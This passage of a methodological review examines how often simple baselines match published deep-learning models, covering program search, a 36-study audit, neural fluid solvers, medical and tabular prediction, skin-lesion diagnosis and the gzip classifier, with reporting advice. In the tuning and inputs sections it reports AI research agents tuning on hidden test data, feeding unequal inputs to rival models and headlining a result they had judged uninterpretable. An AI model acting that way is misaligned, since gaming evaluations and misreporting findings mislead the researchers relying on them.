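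A fourth task was to design a scaffold, a fixed series of calls to a small language model, for answering questions from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Each search method kept the scaffold with the best validation score, measured on three attempts at each of 30 questions. The accuracy of every chosen scaffold fell by more than 10 points on the next year's questions. An even simpler method, asking the model five or ten times and taking the most common answer, fell by only about 5 points and beat every scaffold the searches chose.

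Luck in selection explains much of this. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it takes over 60 attempts per question to get the standard deviation of a score down to half a point, which implies a standard deviation of more than 2 points with three attempts. With three attempts, the best-scoring of 50 equally good scaffolds would look about 5 points better than it really was. When they re-tested the most promising scaffolds with more attempts before choosing, repeated sampling found one that performed about as well as voting over ten answers.

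### Where the gains come from

Gideoni and colleagues attribute most of the gains to what people set up before the search begins, such as how they formulate the problem. For a bound known as the uncertainty inequality, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers rewrote the problem by hand so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large.

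Expert knowledge in the prompt can also skew a comparison. ShinkaEvolve found its best-known packing in three of three runs with its default prompt, which contains hints about circle packing, and in one of three with a minimal prompt. Three runs per prompt are too few to be sure the hints helped, but giving them to only one system is still unfair. Giving every system the same hints doesn't solve the problem, because both baselines did worse with ShinkaEvolve's prompt than with the minimal one. The hints probably address mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make.

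Supporters of program search hold that a discovery is valuable whichever method found it, and Gideoni and colleagues agree, so AlphaEvolve's new bounds still count. But their comparison casts doubt on whether the elaborate search was necessary to find them. They cite a 2026 paper by Tsoukalas and others, including several of AlphaEvolve's developers, in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open mathematical theorems. Those experiments cost hundreds of dollars each, so the result isn't limited to small budgets.

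Some added complexity did help. In the machine-learning competitions, almost no program ran correctly at first, so even the baselines needed an extra step in which the model read the error messages and fixed its code.

### What "cheap" means when both sides use a large model

Linear regression and repeated sampling are both easy to write, but only linear regression is cheap to run. Repeated sampling fits in one file and has no settings of its own, while ShinkaEvolve has dozens. In the mathematical tests, though, repeated sampling cost $20 per problem, the same as ShinkaEvolve, and used the same family of models. Running all three methods cost more than $70 per problem. A reviewer could understand repeated sampling in minutes but might not be able to afford to run it.

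Whether budgets are equal also depends on whether they are measured in money, programs or time. Sampling in rounds uses longer prompts, so each program costs more than in repeated sampling. Repeated sampling can run all its requests at once, and both baselines finished in one to three hours, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten. Each measure therefore favours different methods, and a paper should say which one it used.

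The prompt in AxBench is simple in the same limited way. It takes one sentence to write, but it works because Gemma's developers had already trained the model to follow instructions. Both Peng et al. and Jørgensen and Hansen make this point, and the latter add that the comparison can seem unfair to SAEs. The comparison is fair for someone who only wants the output to mention baseball, since the trained model is available either way. For someone studying how the model stores concepts, a prompt is no substitute, and the difference in means is the more relevant baseline.

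The complex method can even be cheaper when many people share it. Wu and colleagues put the cost of one artificial example at less than $0.00006, so the 144 examples for a concept cost under a cent. For a single concept, that is far cheaper than training an SAE. But examples for 73,728 concepts would cost up to about $640. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE with that many features in about 12 hours on one graphics processor, and renting one for that long probably costs less. The SAE's features would still need labels, and many of the labels would be wrong.

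## How often simple baselines match published results

Papers in which a simple method beats a famous network usually get more attention than papers in which it loses, so single cases may make deep learning look worse than it is. Applying the same test to a whole set of papers and counting the results gives a fairer estimate, and researchers have done this in a few fields. In October 2026, one group tested 36 studies from leading scientific journals and found that in a third of them, a baseline that took less than 30 minutes to run did as well as the published network.

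### The audit of 36 studies

Ellington and colleagues searched open-access articles that appeared between January 2024 and September 2026 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. They kept those that proposed a deep-learning method for supervised prediction, which means learning from examples with known answers. From each paper they took the task that best represented its main claim, and they used the paper's data and metric and, where possible, its data split. The tasks include predicting how RNA folds, how strong a composite material is and how tightly a drug binds to a protein. They chose the tasks before seeing any baseline results, so they couldn't favour papers whose networks were easy to beat.

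Ellington and colleagues then gave each task to Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic. It could write one script and run it once, for up to 30 minutes on four CPU cores with no internet access. It could not use pretrained weights, because a model trained on public data might have seen the test cases. The researchers kept the test answers outside its environment. They repeated this five times per task and took the median simple baseline strength, which is the share of the network's gain that the baseline recovers.

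Across the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. These figures imply the following spread:

| Simple baseline strength | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| 100% or more (matches or beats the network) | 12 |
| About 95% to 100% | 6 |
| 50% to about 95% | 12 |
| Below 50% | 6 |

Of the 180 attempts, 23 crashed without producing a score, nearly all because of ordinary bugs such as reading a non-integer row label as an integer. Counting the crashes as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged. Excluding them seems right for judging how good a simple baseline can be, since a person would have fixed most of these bugs in minutes. But excluding them makes some of the medians unreliable. On one task, predicting an energy level of molecules, only one attempt in five got a score.

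More computation helped a little on a separate set of nine tasks, but with so few tasks, none of the gains was statistically significant. A single attempt had a mean strength of 0.88, and raising the time limit to 150 minutes didn't change that. Ten rounds of revision raised it to 0.92, and five hours of revision raised it to 0.96.

### What counted as simple

The instructions called for a "reasonable baseline model", which need not be simple. Of the 157 scripts that got a score, 85 used gradient-boosted trees and 47 used PyTorch, a neural-network library. At least 25 used neither.

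Boosted trees are easy to run and need little compute, but they can represent far more complicated patterns than a weighted sum, so the audit doesn't show how often linear regression would have matched the networks. If a small neural network trained in half an hour matches the published one, the paper's special architecture, pretraining or size was probably unnecessary for that score, but deep learning may still have been necessary. The count of 12 includes every kind of baseline, so it is best read as the number of studies in which a generic model that needs little compute was good enough.

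### Where the baselines fell short

The six tasks with a strength below 50% were predicting:

- how strongly molecules stick to a catalyst
- which mutations change a gene's activity
- where in the cell a protein ends up
- whether two DNA strands bind
- the energies of a fatty acid called DHA
- the energies of different shapes of a molecule

In all six, the inputs were raw sequences, text descriptions of structures or the coordinates of atoms. Boosted trees need a table with meaningful columns, so someone has to decide how to turn a sequence into numbers. A deep network can learn that conversion from data, which may explain its lead here.

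But the type of input can't be the whole explanation, because the baselines reached nearly full strength on some tasks with similar inputs, such as RNA folding. Crashes also affected all six tasks, and the medians for protein location and DNA binding are each based on two scored attempts.

The ban on pretrained weights probably lowered some of these scores too. Logistic regression on the output of a pretrained protein model is easy to write and takes fairly little compute, and a biologist would probably try it early on. In the gene-perturbation studies, good ready-made representations made simple predictions much stronger. The ban was a sensible precaution against leaked test data, but it ruled out such baselines.

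### How far to trust the audit

The task descriptions stated the published score in at least 23 of the 36 tasks, and the language model read the description in every attempt. The score doesn't reveal the test answers, but it might have affected how the model chose its method. Ellington and colleagues checked the scripts and found no sign that any of them used the published score.

A more serious worry is that Claude Opus 5 had seen the papers or their data during training. Another experiment on nine tasks is somewhat reassuring. The median strength was 0.88 with the full paper and all the training data, 0.82 without the paper, 0.62 with the abstract and a tenth of the training rows, and 0.17 with the abstract and the test inputs but no training data. A model that had memorised the test answers would not have needed the training data. Claude Opus 5 could still have remembered which methods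 tend to work on such problems, as a human expert would.

The same experiment shows how much a baseline's strength can depend on one piece of advice. One task was to predict finger forces from electrical recordings of muscles. Its normal description specifies a separate model for each person and each direction of movement, and with it the baseline had a strength of 1.01. When the full paper replaced that description, the strength was 0.15.

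Ellington and colleagues did not re-run the networks, so their comparisons rely on published scores, which are imperfect targets. For 13 tasks, the original study reported one number from several train-test splits, sometimes an average, while the audit used a single split. In one study, the target was the best of 488 versions of the network, which made it slightly harder to match. In two others, a rival method had scored higher than the study's own network, so the baseline's target was below the state of the art.

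Some of the networks were also only slightly better than a trivial predictor. In predicting the solubility of organic compounds, the trivial predictor's typical error is 1.10 and the network's is 0.95. Because the gap is only 0.15, a change of 0.01 in the baseline's error moves its strength by almost 7 percentage points.

The count of 12 is also uncertain because scores vary between runs. Repeated attempts on the same task typically differed by about 0.10 in strength from best to worst, and six tasks lie just below the line, so other runs could easily have given a count of 9 or 16. Even if all the scores were exact and the 36 papers were a random sample, the sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere between about 20% and 50%.

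### Learned solvers for fluid equations

The most thorough review of a single field concerns the equations that describe moving fluids, such as air around a wing. Engineers usually solve them by dividing space into a grid and calculating the flow in small time steps. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Since about 2016, researchers have trained neural networks on the output of these solvers, hoping to get similar answers faster.

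McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism*, searched for every paper up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve such an equation and compared its speed with a standard solver's. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 reported that machine learning outperformed the standard solver, four reported that it did worse, and two reported mixed results.

McGreivy and Hakim used two rules to judge whether the 76 comparisons in which a neural network beat a standard solver were fair. The first was to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Many papers instead timed the network against the very accurate solver that had produced its training data. A standard solver also runs much faster on a coarser grid, so the same kind of comparison would show a large speedup for the coarse-grid version of a solver over its fine-grid version. The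 second rule was to compare against an efficient solver, since for some equations the best solvers are hundreds of times faster than others.

By these rules, 60 of the 76 papers (79%) had a weak baseline. About 40 broke the accuracy rule, 25 broke the efficiency rule, and a few broke both. Of the rest, 14 had a fair baseline and two were unclear. Papers with fair baselines tended to report smaller gains.

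McGreivy and Hakim then re-ran ten of the weak comparisons with a better standard solver, which beat the network in seven. These are some of the results:

| Method and problem | Published result for the network | Result against a stronger solver |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator, two-dimensional flow | Up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Network for a substance carried along a line | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
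| Network-assisted solver, two-dimensional flow | Up to 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Network for a one-dimensional shock equation | 22 to 75 times faster | 4 to 10 times slower |
| Network for the Poisson equation (used to find pressure) | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

In the first row, the stronger baseline used a 7 × 7 grid instead of a 64 × 64 one, with a method that stores more information in each cell. The Fourier neural operator, one of the best-known learned solvers, still outperformed it, but most of its original advantage had come from the choice of baseline solver.

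The ten re-run papers weren't a random sample, so combining the two numbers gives only a rough estimate. If 79% of the papers had weak baselines and 70% of those would lose to a strong one, about 55% of the claimed wins would disappear. McGreivy and Hakim mostly picked highly cited papers on simple shapes in one or two dimensions, where standard solvers are at their best. They also relied on their own expertise to judge how efficient the solvers were.

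The study also found signs that papers report wins more often than losses. Of the 76 papers that claimed a win, 61 (80%) gave the comparison in the abstract. The study set these against 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy the equation itself and which researchers know to be slower than standard solvers. Only five of those 60 (8%) gave the comparison in the abstract, and only seven mentioned it anywhere, so someone reading only abstracts would see almost nothing but wins. McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence of biased reporting, not proof, and they looked only at fluids.

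*Numerical PDE solvers outperform neural PDE solvers* (Chatain, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, 2025) favoured numerical methods even more strongly. It fitted the unknown coefficients of a standard solver to data. The solver's squared errors were 10 to 100 times smaller than those of the Fourier neural operator and two other networks, and it had 5 to 50 times fewer parameters. But the solver had the right form from the start. It already contained every term in the test equations, so it only had to learn which terms mattered and how much, and some of the data came from the same type of solver run on a finer grid. The test is fair for an engineer who knows the equation, but it gives little evidence about problems where nobody knows it, which is where a flexible network should help most.

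### When a learned solver saves computing time

A comparison of speed per answer, even a fair one, leaves out the cost of creating the network. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, work out how many times someone has to use a learned solver before it saves any computation. Suppose training needs $N$ example solutions that cost $c_{\text{data}}$ each, plus $C_{\text{train}}$ for the training itself. If the network then takes $c_{\text{net}}$ per answer and a standard solver of the same accuracy takes $c_{\text{solver}}$, the break-even number of answers is

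$$Q^* = \frac{N\,c_{\text{data}} + C_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{solver}} - c_{\text{net}}}$$

The training solutions are usually at least as accurate as the network, so computing each one takes at least $c_{\text{solver}}$. In that case, $Q^*$ is larger than $N$. For example, a network trained on 1,000 solutions can't save computation overall until someone has used it more than 1,000 times.

For example, suppose a network trains for an hour on 1,000 solutions that each took 1 second to compute, for a total of 4,600 seconds. A standard solver needs 0.5 seconds per answer, and the network needs 0.01. The network is 50 times faster, but it saves time overall only after about 9,400 answers (4,600 / 0.49). Even an infinitely fast network would need 9,200. The large speed-ups in abstracts therefore have little to do with whether a learned solver is worth building.

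Huang and colleagues found that the Fourier neural operator, applied to fluid flow through porous material, had to produce more than 30,000 solutions with errors below 1% before it required less total computation than a standard solver. On a finer grid, it had to produce about 900,000. The finer grid increased the network's computation but not its accuracy, which depended on the training data. The standard solver could therefore match that accuracy on a coarse grid. In one application from the original Fourier neural operator paper, a 440-fold speed-up per solution falls to about 1.5-fold once data generation and training are included.

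Not all of their results count against the networks. When they trained the Fourier neural operator themselves, its error was 30 to 40% lower than the published error. They also found that how the networks rank depends heavily on the benchmark. The Fourier neural operator beats U-Net, a network first designed for images, on every task in one benchmark collection, but on only 43% in another and 20% in a third.

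### Clinical prediction

The evidence on simple baselines in medicine comes from a much smaller set of papers. Wolfrath and colleagues looked for recent, well-cited papers in established journals whose data other researchers could get, and chose five. They say they didn't choose the papers for any particular flaw. They could re-run only four of the five models because the sepsis model's test data were never public.

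Logistic regression came close to three of the four complex models and had a clearly higher AUC than the fourth, so none of these studies gives a strong reason to prefer the complex model.

Five papers are too few to estimate a rate, though, and all four re-run models used a modest number of columns, such as age, symptoms and lab values, so the results don't carry over to X-rays or doctors' notes. McGreivy and Hakim cite larger reviews covering hundreds of papers on medical machine learning. These reviews list weak baselines among the common problems, alongside test data leaking into training and too little testing on outside patients, but they don't report how often a simple model would have won.

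### Tabular data

Those clinical records are tabular data, with one row per case and one column per measurement. Ellington and colleagues cite a 2022 benchmark of 45 tabular datasets, on which ensembles of decision trees beat the deep networks of the time on medium-sized tables. The trees stayed ahead even after an extensive search for good network settings. A paper that proposes a network for tabular data therefore needs a boosted-tree baseline as well as a linear one.

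Tree ensembles have since lost that lead on smaller tables. Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in January 2025 that TabPFN, a Transformer pretrained on millions of artificial tables, beat tuned tree ensembles on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. It is quick to apply because it needs no training on the new table. A 2022 result about networks trained from scratch is therefore no longer enough to choose between trees and networks, and a careful comparison now includes a pretrained model. The 36-study audit doesn't cover such models because it excluded pretrained weights. The language model's frequent choice of boosted trees shows only that trees are still a natural option when pretrained weights are excluded.

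Simple methods also do well on some tabular problems where the aim is to find good settings rather than predict a value. *Can AI be Easy?* describes tests on software-engineering tasks, such as configuring a server for speed, where measuring each configuration takes substantial resources. Across 124 tasks, an 80-line program that chooses what to measure next got 85 to 95% of the way to the best known result with fewer than 100 measurements. In another test, a 30-line text filter for finding relevant research papers matched a more complex one on three of four collections using about a third of the labelled examples. On the fourth, it learned faster but ultimately missed more of the relevant papers.

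The developers of these programs tested their own work, partly on a task collection from the same group, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. They do not expect their results to carry over to generating text or code, to vision and speech, or to certifying safety-critical systems.

### Skin lesions: an older network against two language models

Simple models usually do badly at vision tasks. In October 2026, *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026) compared a cheap baseline, an old neural network, with general-purpose language models that accept images. The test was small, covering 200 skin lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses.

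Lynch, a dermatologist, used Inception v3, a convolutional neural network that Google published in 2015. Networks of this type scan an image for small local patterns. Lynch trained a version of it further on 68,011 public skin images, which took about twenty minutes on one graphics processor. The language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each received a close-up and a skin-microscope image of the lesion and a list of six possible diagnoses, but no examples to learn from.

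| Correct diagnoses | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 lesions | 84 | 85 | 125 |
| Melanoma (30) | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Basal cell carcinoma (25) | 25 | 18 | 24 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma (25) | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch (20) | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Mole (50) | 16 | 33 | 37 |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth (50) | 13 | 6 | 26 |

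Inception v3, the older network, was right on 62% of the 200 lesions, and each language model was right on 42%. That 40-lesion difference is far more than chance would produce. A rule that called everything a mole would be right on 25%, so the language models beat it by about 17 points and Inception v3 beat it by about 37.

Much of the lead comes from the harmless lesions. On melanoma, the most dangerous diagnosis in the set, 13 correct against 11 is no real difference, but the errors differed. Of the 30 melanomas, Inception v3 called 14 a mole or a seborrhoeic keratosis, both harmless. GPT-6 Astra called at most 8 harmless. It called 14 a basal cell carcinoma, which is the wrong cancer but would still lead to treatment or a biopsy. A doctor who relied only on the named diagnosis would therefore have sent home more melanoma patients with Inception v3. Lynch seems to have used a separate threshold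 for deciding whom to discharge, which may have reduced such errors.

The test also favoured Inception v3. Lynch removed every photo of the test lesions and patients from its training data, but the remaining training images came from the archive of the same international collaboration that released the test set, so the two sets probably share cameras, clinics and labelling habits. Clinical models often do worse at a new hospital, and this network might too. Doctors had also been worried enough about every lesion in the test to cut it out, so the set is harder than the lesions a family doctor usually sees.

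The result reflects specialised training more than age. EMJ's *Skin Cancer Diagnosis AI Falls Short of Experts* describes a separate study in *JAMA Dermatology*, in which PanDerm, a newer model specialised for skin images, classified 72.2% of lesions correctly. An older kind of model, a convolutional network, classified 56.7% correctly, and dermatologists with more than ten years of experience classified 74.2% correctly. According to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, that study used 1,117 cases and 652 physicians, so it was much larger than Lynch's. Anyone who proposes a general language model or a new specialised model for diagnosis should compare it with a small specialised network.

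### What the rates apply to

The counts from different fields look similar, but they measure different things:

| Field | Count | Meaning of the count | Papers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sciences (Ellington and colleagues) | 12 of 36 | A cheap baseline matched the network | Leading journals, open data |
| Fluid equations (McGreivy and Hakim) | 60 of 76 | The paper's own baseline was weak | Claimed wins up to April 2023 |
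| Fluid equations, re-run (McGreivy and Hakim) | 7 of 10 | A better solver beat the network | Mostly highly cited papers with weak baselines |
| Recommender systems, 2019 | 11 of 12 | Simple methods could beat the network | Papers whose code still ran |
| Document search, 2019 | 65 of 109 | The best result was below an old keyword method's | Papers with scores on one collection |

A comparison against a weak baseline is flawed, but the network may still be better. So the 79% for fluid equations and the 33% from the audit don't show that one field is more than twice as bad as the other.

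The audit's figure is the most useful for judging a new paper, because Ellington and colleagues fixed the sample in advance and ran the same test on every study. If a paper in a leading journal proposes a deep network for a supervised prediction task and shares its data, a generic model trained in under half an hour has roughly a one-in-three chance of matching it. The audit is much less informative about any particular field, since it includes only three to six tasks from each.

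It's unclear whether selecting papers that share data and code raises or lowers these rates. Researchers who share their data and code may also be more careful with baselines, which would make the rate higher among papers that share nothing. But open data may go with easier, well-studied tasks on which generic models do unusually well, and the rate among papers that share nothing would then be lower.

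None of these counts covers tasks such as writing text, generating images or designing new proteins. Ellington and colleagues left out generative models because their results are harder to score, and they mention protein structure prediction as a major advance from deep learning. A rate from supervised prediction isn't evidence that deep learning as a whole adds little.

These rates will also go out of date. The review of fluid equations covers papers only up to early 2023, and tree ensembles lost their lead on small tables less than three years after the 2022 benchmark. Baselines are improving too, since a language model can now write and run one in less than half an hour.

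## Choosing, tuning and reporting a simple baseline

Most misleading comparisons in these fields come from a few practical decisions: which baselines to run, how much to tune them, what data to give them and how to score them. Mistakes usually favour the complex model, but some of the worst favour the simple one.

### Which baselines to run

A paper that claims better predictions should report three other scores next to its own. One belongs to a trivial predictor, one to a carefully specified simple model, and one to the strongest older method on the task. These are reasonable first choices for some common tasks:

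| Task | Trivial predictor | Simple model | Strong older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon forecasting | Last value, last season's value, mean | Direct linear autoregression with a ridge penalty | PatchTST |
| Forecasting short single series | Last season's value | Automatic ARIMA | Average of several classical methods |
| Recommending items | Most popular items | ItemKNN or SLIM | Mult-VAE |
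| Classifying texts | Most common class | Linear classifier on word counts | Fine-tuned BERT |
| Predicting from tables | Most common class or average | Logistic or linear regression | Boosted trees, or TabPFN on small tables |

The trivial predictor should suit the metric. The training mean minimises squared error, and the training median minimises absolute error. The table should also include raw scores, because a ratio can hide the fact that every method failed. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 800 attempts by AI agents at 100 research projects built from published science. In one attempt, the agent modified an object detector and reported a 9.8-fold improvement in average precision. The score had risen from 0.015 to 0.150, but a usable detector needs well over 0.5.

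Wolfrath and colleagues point out that many medical papers mistakenly enter each measurement into logistic regression once, unchanged, and then dismiss the result. Logistic regression has to be linear in its weights, but not in its inputs. If very low and very high blood pressure both raise the risk of death, a model with only the raw reading can't represent that, but one with an extra column for its square can. Wolfrath and colleagues also allow products of two inputs, extra weight on rare outcomes and, when there are many inputs, a penalty that removes weak ones.

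Small choices like these can decide the comparison. In *Rethinking Complex Neural Network Architectures for Document Classification*, Adhikari, Ram and colleagues (2019) ran two linear models on the same weighted word counts, both with a standard library's default settings. On Reuters news articles, logistic regression had an F1 of 74.8, and a linear support vector machine, which fits the same kind of weighted sum but penalises errors differently, had 86.1. The best neural network had 87.0, so its lead would have been about 12 points if the paper had reported only the logistic regression, and about one point if it had reported only the support vector machine. On film reviews, however, both linear models were 9 to 10 points behind the network, so the choice between them would not have changed the conclusion.

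Authors should also re-run the older method instead of copying its published score. Adhikari and colleagues re-ran HAN, an older network, on their own split of the Yelp reviews and got 67.9% accuracy. Its published accuracy was 70.5%, which is higher than the 68.7% of their own best model. On film reviews, the re-run scored higher than the published result, at 51.2% compared with 49.4%. Neither dataset has an agreed split, so the published scores were not comparable with theirs.

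### Equal tuning

Suppose two methods are equally good, and the scores of their possible settings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. A researcher who tries $n$ settings and keeps the best one can expect it to score this many points above a typical setting:

$$E_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

Here $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi(x)^{n-1}$ is the chance that the other $n-1$ trials all score below $x$. The result is 1.54 points for 10 trials and 2.51 for 100. A paper that tries 100 settings of its own network and 10 of the baseline will therefore show a lead of about one point on average, even though neither method is better. If it runs the baseline only once, with typical settings, the average lead is about 2.5 points.

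How much of this lead carries over to the test data depends on why the settings score differently. If some settings really are better, the best one stays better. If the differences are luck, for instance in which cases landed in the validation set, the gain vanishes on new data. When half of the variance is luck, half of the gain remains:

| Settings tried | Gain on validation data | Test gain, no luck | Test gain, half luck | Test gain, all luck |
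|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0 |

Separate test data therefore protect against luck but not against unequal tuning effort. Real scores aren't normally distributed, because most methods have a maximum score they can reach and many settings that score very badly, so the gain from extra trials usually levels off after fewer trials than the table shows.

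Tuning on the test data removes even the protection that held-out data gives against lucky results. In one of the attempts that Fei and colleagues describe, the agent sent 128 requests to the official scoring service and kept the decision thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on the hidden test data.

An equal tuning budget can mean the same number of trials or the same amount of computation. Hundreds of ridge regression trials may take as long as one neural network trial, so equal computation usually favours the simple method. Either rule is defensible if the paper states it. The *Reproducibility Checklist* from NAACL, a language-research conference, lists what readers need: the exact number of runs, the range of each setting, how the authors chose among them, and the validation score corresponding to each test score. Trials of every simple model should count towards the total, so five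 models with 10 settings each make 50 trials. The authors should pick the winner on validation data.

### Equal inputs

Another attempt described by Fei and colleagues shows how inputs can determine the result of a comparison. The agent compared boosted trees with an LSTM, a recurrent neural network, on hourly readings with weather data. The trees had an average error of 5.95% and the LSTM 48.79%, and the agent concluded that deep sequence models were unnecessary.

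The trees had received the target's values from 1, 3, 24 and 168 hours earlier, plus rolling averages. The LSTM had received only the weather, the time of day and whether it was a working hour. The agent wrote in a code comment that the past values go "to the shallow model only". It then found in its analysis that the strongest predictor was the value from one hour earlier, which it had not given to the LSTM.

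Running both models with and without past values would have separated the effect of the model from the effect of the inputs. The agent ran only two of those four combinations, and they differ in both model and inputs. The 8.2-fold gap probably comes mostly from the past values, but the experiment can't show how much of it does.

A similar attempt compared an additive model, which sums one curve per input, with an LSTM for forecasting heating and cooling loads. The additive model's error was 22.4% lower. But the LSTM had an $R^2$ of only 0.076, so its squared error was just 7.6% below that of predicting the mean, and the agent considered values above 0.6 typical. The agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable" when reviewing its own work, yet opened the abstract with it. A baseline that repeats the last value would have taken one line of code and given readers a usable reference point.

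Two models have equal inputs if they receive the same information, even in different formats. For example, boosted trees need past values as separate columns, while an LSTM can read them as a sequence. Pretraining is harder to equalise, because a pretrained model has also learned from data that the baseline was not trained on. A paper can give the simple model the pretrained model's representations as inputs, or state that it is comparing whole systems.

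### The gzip classifier

The best-known simple baseline with a wrong score is a text classifier built on gzip, a common file-compression program. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *“Low-Resource” Text Classification*, proposed it as a light alternative to neural networks. Compression saves space by exploiting repetition, so two texts that share words compress better together than two unrelated ones. With $C(x)$ as the compressed length of text $x$ and $xy$ as the two texts joined, the distance between them is

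$$d(x, y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}$$

In one example, a sentence about a flying robot and a sentence about a swimming medal both compress to 72 bytes. When each is joined to a third sentence, about a flying microrobot, the first pair compresses to 122 bytes and the second to 130, so the two robot sentences are closer. To classify a text, the method finds the two closest training texts and uses their labels. It needs no training and takes 14 lines of Python. Jiang and colleagues reported that it beat BERT on all five datasets that were unlike BERT's training data, four of them in low-resource languages.

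When the two neighbours had different labels, the code counted the answer as correct if either label was right. Suppose that for 60 of 100 test texts both neighbours have the right label, for 20 exactly one does, and for 20 neither does. The published rule gives an accuracy of 80%, but guessing between the two labels would give 70% on average. *Low-Resource Text Classification* (2023), a blog post about the paper, credits Ken Schutte with finding the problem and says the usual remedy is to take the closer neighbour's label, which is the same as using one neighbour.

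Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, recalculated the scores and added a linear classifier on word counts:

| Accuracy, full training data | gzip, ties counted as right | gzip, ties guessed | gzip, one neighbour | Linear classifier | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda news | 0.891 | 0.828 | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.838 |
| Kirundi news | 0.905 | 0.807 | 0.858 | 0.899 | 0.879 |
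| Swahili news | 0.927 | 0.842 | 0.850 | 0.899 | 0.897 |
| 20News | 0.685 | 0.563 | 0.607 | 0.853 | 0.868 |
| Ohsumed (medical) | 0.484 | 0.331 | 0.362 | 0.681 | 0.741 |
| Reuters, 8 topics | 0.954 | 0.905 | 0.915 | 0.974 | 0.982 |
| Reuters, 52 topics | 0.892 | 0.833 | 0.851 | 0.949 | 0.960 |
| Average | 0.820 | 0.730 | 0.754 | 0.878 | 0.881 |

When ties are broken fairly, gzip loses to BERT on all seven datasets, though only narrowly on Kinyarwanda. The seven exclude the Filipino dataset, one of gzip's original five wins, because its training and test texts appear to have been identical, presumably through a loading error. On the fifth of those wins, Chinese news in Latin letters, gzip still has the highest accuracy with random tie-breaking, according to *gzip+kNN*, a blog post by the paper's first author.

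In the post, the first author denies that the code had a bug. The paper's appendix documents the rule, which gives an upper bound on accuracy, and Jiang and colleagues applied the same rule to the other nearest-neighbour methods in the study. But the first author accepts that comparing an upper bound with BERT's ordinary accuracy was unfair, and that the paper should have included the random version.

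Jiang and colleagues compared gzip with logistic regression on word counts on seven standard English datasets, and logistic regression won on four, even with ties scored generously for gzip. They left logistic regression out on the other five datasets, where the paper most needed a simple baseline. Opitz's linear classifier beats BERT on all three African-language datasets in the table. With five training texts per class, it beats both BERT and gzip on all three by a wide margin.

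### What to report about cost

The gzip classifier has no trained parameters and BERT has 109 million, so a table of parameter counts would make gzip look far cheaper. But gzip has to compress every test text together with every training text. On DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries, with 100 training texts per class, Opitz measured these times for labelling the test set on a laptop:

| Method | Accuracy | Time |
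|---|---|---|
| gzip, one neighbour | 0.779 | About 16 hours |
| Share of words in common, one neighbour | 0.825 | About 5 minutes |
| Linear classifier | 0.936 | 1.9 seconds |

The linear classifier's time excludes training and benefits from optimised library code, so the table somewhat exaggerates its advantage. But optimising the slower method's code probably wouldn't close a gap between two seconds and 16 hours.

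A cost report should therefore include, for the baseline as well as the new model:

- training time, with all the tuning trials and failed runs included
- time per prediction, and how many predictions the model makes at once
- the processor or graphics card, the number of threads, and the memory used
- the number of parameters, plus any training data the model has to keep

Training time matters most to someone who refits a model every day, and prediction time to someone who fits it once and uses it a million times. Timings are comparable only if they are measured on the same machine. If the network needs a graphics card and the baseline doesn't, the paper should give both set-ups and, if possible, the price of renting each.

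### Repeated runs and uncertainty

Training a neural network twice with the same settings gives different scores. Adhikari and colleagues trained each network five times and reported the mean and standard deviation. On a set of research abstracts, their recurrent network had a mean F1 of 70.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A rival model, SGM, was listed at 71.0. Adhikari and colleagues copied that figure, which was SGM's maximum score, because they couldn't reproduce it. By the formula above, the best of five runs should be about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so their own network's best run should score about 71.1. SGM's apparent lead could come entirely from comparing a maximum with a mean.

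Ordinary least squares gives the same weights every time it is fitted to the same data, so repeated runs show no variation. Its score still depends on which cases are in the training and test sets. Researchers should vary the data split for both the baseline and the model compared with it, and state what the error bars cover.

When two methods share a test set, the informative cases are those that only one of them gets right. Suppose a network gets 86% of 1,000 cases right and a baseline gets 85%. If they disagree on 50 cases, with the network right on 30 and the baseline on 20, a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 20% of the time. If they disagree on only 14 cases, with the network right on 12, the chance is about 1%. The gap is one point in both examples, but only the second is much evidence that the network is better. Publishing each method's individual predictions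 lets readers run this test.

Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, argues that nobody has shown that rules about error bars improve papers, and asks why readers should care whether an author who runs code ten times accounts properly for normal approximations. Recht has a point about the formalities. Error bars would not have revealed the gzip tie rule or the LSTM's missing inputs, and the results of the badly tuned matrix factorisation on MovieLens had a tiny standard deviation. But the SGM example shows that readers need to know how many runs a number comes from and whether it is a mean or a maximum.

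### What the checklists ask for

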